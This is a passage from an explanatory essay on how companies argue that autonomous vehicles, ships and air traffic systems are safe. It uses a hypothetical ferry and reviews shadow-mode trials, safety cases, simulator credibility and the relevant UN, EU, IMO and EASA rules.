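All five claims also have to be true at once. An assessor who is 95% confident in each claim can be between 75% and 95% confident that all five are true. The figure is near 95% if the doubts all concern the same possible fault, such as an inaccurate hull model, and near 75% if each claim could fail for a different reason.

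Even if all five are true, they don't cover a fire or a broken steering motor. Wagner and Carlan point out that the safety case for the driving software has to fit inside the safety case for the whole vehicle, and they recommend writing down what each assumes about the other. The ferry's software might assume that the rudder reaches any ordered angle within 12 seconds. Someone else then has to guarantee this with evidence from the steering gear.

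### When a link breaks

Safety engineers call a finding that undermines an argument a defeater. A defeater removes a reason for believing that the ferry is safe, but doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Suppose the shore radar shows that the software missed two small boats in August, both in waves of more than a metre. The owner could improve the software and repeat the test, add a lookout, or narrow the top claim to calmer water.

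Narrowing the claim takes the least work of these options, but it is also the easiest to misuse. Two boats are too few to show that waves caused the misses. If only 40 small boats crossed the ferry's path in calm water that summer, and the software misses one in 50 even in those conditions, it had a 45% chance of detecting them all. The owner should test the narrower claim on new crossings, because it was drawn from the August log.

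Writing down the defeaters before the trial begins makes it harder to excuse failures later. If the owner has already stated that a single undetected boat will reopen the second claim, they can't easily dismiss two undetected boats in September as unusual.

### UL 4600 and the Open Autonomy framework

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. It requires a safety case but sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. It lists topics the safety case must address, and Wagner and Carlan describe this approach as a repeated question to engineers, "Have you considered this?" Developers can use simulated results but must argue that the simulator is good enough for the claim those results support. The standard also provides for independent assessment and for rechecking the argument when the system changes.

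The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework is a template for writing a safety case. It comes from Edge Case Research, a consultancy that advises developers of autonomous vehicles. The template's argument has three parts, covering the developer's safety culture, the vehicle's engineering, and its operation on the road.

The framework distinguishes evidence from safety performance indicators. Evidence supports a claim, and engineers mostly collect it before the assessment. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold that warns engineers when a claim might be false. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, measure harm or near harm during operation. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults, can be measured earlier, in simulation and road tests, and may predict the lagging ones.

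For the ferry, a leading indicator might be how often the software loses track of a ship within a mile. Suppose this happened twice per 100 crossings in shadow mode, and nine times in the first 100 crossings with the software steering. If the underlying rate were still two, nine or more would occur by chance in only about one in 4,200 sets of 100 crossings. The software may steer closer to the shore than the masters did, and the radar may pick up more clutter there. Whatever the cause, the shadow log no longer represents the conditions in which the software is working.

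Wagner and Carlan say that the company must investigate a difference of this kind, and that a violated claim could mean grounding the fleet. Simulation and test results serve as predictions, and the company gains confidence in them by comparing them with what happens in operation. This seems the right way to use shadow evidence too, at least for indicators such as lost radar tracks, which don't depend much on who is steering.

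The framework starts from the premise that a developer can't have enough crash data before the first driverless trip. It relies on positive trust balance, an idea Koopman and Wagner proposed in 2020, which combines testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from operation. This partly answers Koopman's objection to collecting miles as proof, since the company has other reasons to expect the first trip to be safe. But those reasons are mostly about how the company works, and a careful company can still have a wrong model of how cyclists behave.

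Wagner and Carlan reject setting a low standard at launch and promising that later updates will fix the bugs. They also admit that it is hard to decide in advance how to respond to a failed indicator, because safety then competes with keeping the vehicles in service. The ferry's owner would face the same conflict if an indicator failed on a summer weekend with a full car deck. The paper describes a method but gives no results from vehicles that used it. Edge Case has published the upper nine levels of the argument but not the detailed templates, so outsiders can examine its structure more easily than they can judge how much work it requires.

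### What the York guidance adds

Neither UL 4600 nor the framework explains in detail how to argue that a neural network does its job. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, explains this step by step, from the network's safety requirements through its data and training to its verification and deployment. Wagner and Carlan suggest using its argument patterns to fill in the lower levels of their framework.

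AMLAS calls for verifying a network on data its developers did not have while building it. This matters for shadow mode because companies use the same recordings to improve software and to show that it works. If the ferry's engineers spent September training the ship detector on the summer's recordings, a good score on those recordings in October would be almost no evidence that it works on new crossings. They should set aside whole days of crossings at the start, rather than scattered clips, because two clips recorded a minute apart show the same ships in the same light.

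A companion guide from York, SACE, covers the whole system in its surroundings, including what happens when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The ferry's safety case would need to cover what happens if fog arrives halfway across the strait.

### What developers have published

According to Wagner and Carlan, Uber's self-driving division was the first company to use a safety case for self-driving cars. One of its test cars had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Edge Case reviewed Uber's framework before publication. Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, bought the division in 2021 and published the top four levels of its own argument in 2023. The argument's main claims are that the vehicle drives well in normal conditions, fails safely, and copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company keeps improving it and deserves trust.

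In spring 2025 Aurora began running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston, after announcing that it had completed the safety case for that route. The published levels of the safety case contain Aurora's claims but not the underlying test results, so readers can't check whether the results support the claims.

Waymo's framework, also from 2023, is meant to show an absence of unreasonable risk. It covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation, and combines real and simulated performance in its safety indicators. It includes a separate assessment of how credible the evidence and argument are. In 2025 Waymo followed this with criteria for deciding whether a new software release is ready.

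Outsiders can learn from these publications that simulation counts as evidence, but not how much weight it carries. A company might approve a release because road tests went well despite poor simulated results, or because simulated results were good despite poor road tests, and either decision would fit the same public framework. A more informative publication would give one complete branch of the argument, for example by stating the maximum allowed rate of dangerous cut-ins, the simulated rate, the simulator's measured error, and the rate on the road a year later.

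### Driverless road vehicles

The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 come in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN regulations adopted in June normally enter into force the following January.

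The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which the law firm Sidley wrote before the vote, explains that the regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making. An American manufacturer therefore doesn't have to follow it until the US government writes a matching rule.

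A draft global regulation from January 2026 required a driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone.

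According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. This approach makes sense for a machine that meets countless situations, because a manufacturer could tune its software to pass any fixed list of tests. But two authorities can reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

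The summary of the technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists three kinds of test (virtual, track and real-world), and shadow mode is not one of them. A manufacturer could present a shadow log as real-world testing, because the inputs are real, or as virtual testing, because the outcomes are calculated. The choice matters because virtual tools have to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. If a manufacturer claims that its software in shadow mode would have avoided a crash, the program that calculated that outcome is a simulator and ought to meet those criteria too.

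The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to assess a simulation's credibility by examining five properties: what it can represent, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are properly trained, and whether it suits its purpose. The manufacturer documents this assessment, and the approval authority examines it. The last property is the easiest to overlook. A simulator that predicts braking distances to within a metre may be unfit to show that a car can negotiate a merge if nobody has checked how its simulated drivers respond.

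The regulation also requires manufacturers to report on vehicles in service, both promptly after serious occurrences and in regular summaries. Its first version covered only small production series, so the European Commission planned, according to the recitals, to write requirements by July 2024 for driverless vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. Lane-keeping systems stayed under an older UN regulation.

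The UN rules also include reporting. A draft guidance document, described by GlobalAutoRegs, provides report templates and defines thresholds for "critical occurrences". These thresholds work like the triggers in a shadow run, since they determine which events people outside the company see. If only crashes above a certain severity count, an authority won't learn about a hundred near misses at the same junction. Reporting begins only once the system is in service, so it doesn't cover a manufacturer's silent trials.

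Britain and the European Commission have proposed extending the approach to virtual testing in Regulation 185 to other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, those discussing the proposal have not yet settled what qualifications authorities and their test laboratories need, how many levels of credibility there should be, or what safety margins should cover a simulator's errors. The question of qualifications may be the most important, because an authority without its own simulation specialists can confirm that a manufacturer has filled in every part of the credibility document, but may not notice that the manufacturer validated its tyre model only on dry roads.

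### The MASS Code for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), in May 2026. The Code has been available for voluntary use since 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, so it does not cover the car ferry, though it might cover the cargo ship the ferry meets in the strait. The ferry's owner could still use the Code as a model if the national authority agreed.

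The Code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. A company seeking approval goes through five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. Before testing starts, the company submits a plan for verification and validation, which must cover high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states. The plan must also ensure that the testing creates no new hazards. On a ship in silent mode, that would include checking that the software is cut off from the rudder.

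The Code recommends model tests or simulations before a full-scale test, but says simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". It gives no criteria for judging a simulator. The company can propose its own methods, and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) decides whether to accept them, so two flag states could reach opposite decisions about the same simulator.

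A ship can begin operating while tests continue if the flag state gives it a provisional certificate, limited to a stated period and area. The company must first have tested the individual systems, and the flag state must have accepted any simulation results. The Code also calls for extra protection during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship meant to sail without a crew might keep one aboard. This amounts to a form of staged authority, though the Code doesn't use that term or set the number of crossings or encounters needed to move to the next stage.

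IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that some delegations were unsure during the negotiations whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The adopted text assigns this task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state. One delegation insisted on its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so a company testing near a foreign coast would be wise to ask both governments.

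The Code does not mention shadow mode and may not apply to ships that use it. Under the Code, a ship is autonomous when technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. Software that only logs its commands does neither, so a shipowner can arguably run it for years without a certificate. This makes shadow mode easy to start, but it also means that nobody outside the company checks how the owner runs it. Advisory mode is less clear, because good advice could count as augmenting the officer's work.

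Several of the Code's general provisions would still improve a silent trial. Ships have to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. That is far too short for a shadow run, since engineers may discover a fault months later. The Code also calls for an additional survey after major changes to the relevant systems. These changes may include software updates that affect a system's stability or compatibility. It also calls for a simple means of overriding the navigation software that is independent of that software, so that a crash can't also disable the override.

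IMO's earlier *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* deal with trials more directly. They call for plans to limit the effects of failures during a trial, and for the people involved to have access to the basis for the automated system's judgements. That access would help a master decide whether an odd turn is a mistake or a response to a boat that nobody on the bridge has noticed.

### From a voluntary code to a mandatory one

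IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory code for autonomous ships by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to the committee's report, several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept its 2030 target for adoption, while accepting that it might have to revisit the date.

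In the meantime, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report what they learn from using the voluntary code. The committee agreed to this phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to design it. The committee deferred the framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data store to its December 2026 session.

The design of the template will determine what evidence is available for the mandatory code. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry association, wanted standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Other delegations warned against too much paperwork, especially for developing countries. If the form records only accidents and failures, IMO will be unable to calculate rates, because it won't know how many voyages or encounters passed without incident. If it covers only ships with certificates,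 it will leave out silent trials on ordinary ships, which may include far more encounters.

Classification societies, the private companies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them, have moved faster. DNV's class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, called AROS, took effect in January 2025. A notation is a label in a ship's records that shows which of DNV's rules the ship meets. The AROS notations treat navigation, engineering, operations and safety separately, and record how each is controlled, from remote control to full autonomy. A ship could have approval for supervised autonomous navigation while its engines stay under ordinary control. This helps a safety case because the owner must state exactly which function the evidence concerns. DNV also publishes a recommended practice on assuring simulation models, which covers some of what the MASS Code leaves out.

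### Air traffic and aircraft

European air traffic researchers run shadow-mode trials at a set stage of development. The European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM) divides the life of a new concept into phases numbered V0 to V7, from the need for a change to the retirement of the equipment. Researchers define the concept in V1, test whether it is feasible in V2, and try out a nearly finished version in V3, using real-time simulations, shadow-mode trials and live trials. Manufacturers then build the product in V4.

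Researchers use the method to check whether the project is building the right system, which is separate from checking whether the system meets its specification. A shared flight record could meet every technical requirement and still be useless to a controller watching 15 aircraft. Researchers group the results into several cases, including one for safety and one for human factors, so that a good result for cost can't hide a bad one for safety.

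After a system completes V3, it still needs a safety assessment before it enters service, because EU law requires an air traffic organisation to assess any change to its equipment or procedures. If the national authority decides to review the change, the organisation can't begin using it until the authority approves. A shadow trial such as the one at Ängelholm can contribute to the safety assessment, but the organisation still has to explain why controllers who only watched traffic in the trial would also handle it safely.

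The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance on machine learning, both in aircraft and on the ground, in a 2024 concept paper. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications based on that paper. The guidance sorts applications by how much authority the software has. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software works in a team with one, and Level 3 software acts with far greater independence. The guidance covers the first two levels in detail, but not yet the third. If the ferry's avoidance software were an aircraft system, its advisory mode would fall under Level 1, while a version that steered without supervision would fall under Level 3.

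EASA expects companies to define the conditions in which the software will work, show that the training data cover them, and keep the final test data separate from the training data. It also expects monitoring after the system enters service. A shadow run could supply much of the data, though the company would still have to stage or simulate emergencies.

### Who has to be convinced

In all three sectors, the company that wants to use the system bears the burden of proof, but the sectors differ in how closely anyone checks the company's evidence.

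| Rules | Who has to show that the simulator is valid | Is shadow mode named? | Who can refuse the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and EU rules for road vehicles | The manufacturer, against published credibility criteria | Not among the three kinds of test in the UN technical regulation | The approval authority, in countries that approve vehicles before sale |
| MASS Code for cargo ships, voluntary | The company seeking approval, by methods the flag state accepts | No | The flag state |
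| E-OCVM and EU rules for air traffic | The research project, then the air traffic organisation | Yes, as a method of late validation | The project's managers during research; the national authority before a reviewed change enters service |

The rules for road vehicles set the most detailed requirements for simulators, and air traffic control has the most experience with shadow mode. Neither sector has set criteria for the calculated outcomes of a shadow run. The sectors probably differ because they use shadow mode for different purposes. Air traffic trials mainly test whether controllers can work with new equipment, which people can observe directly. A car company that claims its software would have prevented a collision has to work out what would have happened if the software had been driving.

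The power to refuse also varies in practice. California could suspend Cruise's permits within weeks of the San Francisco accident because the state had issued them. A classification society can withhold a notation, which may make a ship harder to insure, but it can't forbid the ship to sail unless a government has given it that authority. Inside a company, the person who can stop a release may find it harder to do so if their boss has promised it to investors.

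Most of these powers apply only when the software is about to take control. A company can run it silently for years beforehand, try several sets of triggers, and submit the results that look best. If the software had a 20% chance of producing a clean log in each silent trial, five trials would have a 67% chance of producing at least one. An authority that received only that log could not tell how many other trials the company had run.

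The MASS Code's procedure could prevent this, because the flag state approves the test plan before the tests begin and may review progress. If the plan included the shadow run, with its triggers, software version and closing date, the company would have to account for every trial it had announced. Medical researchers register drug trials in advance for the same reason.
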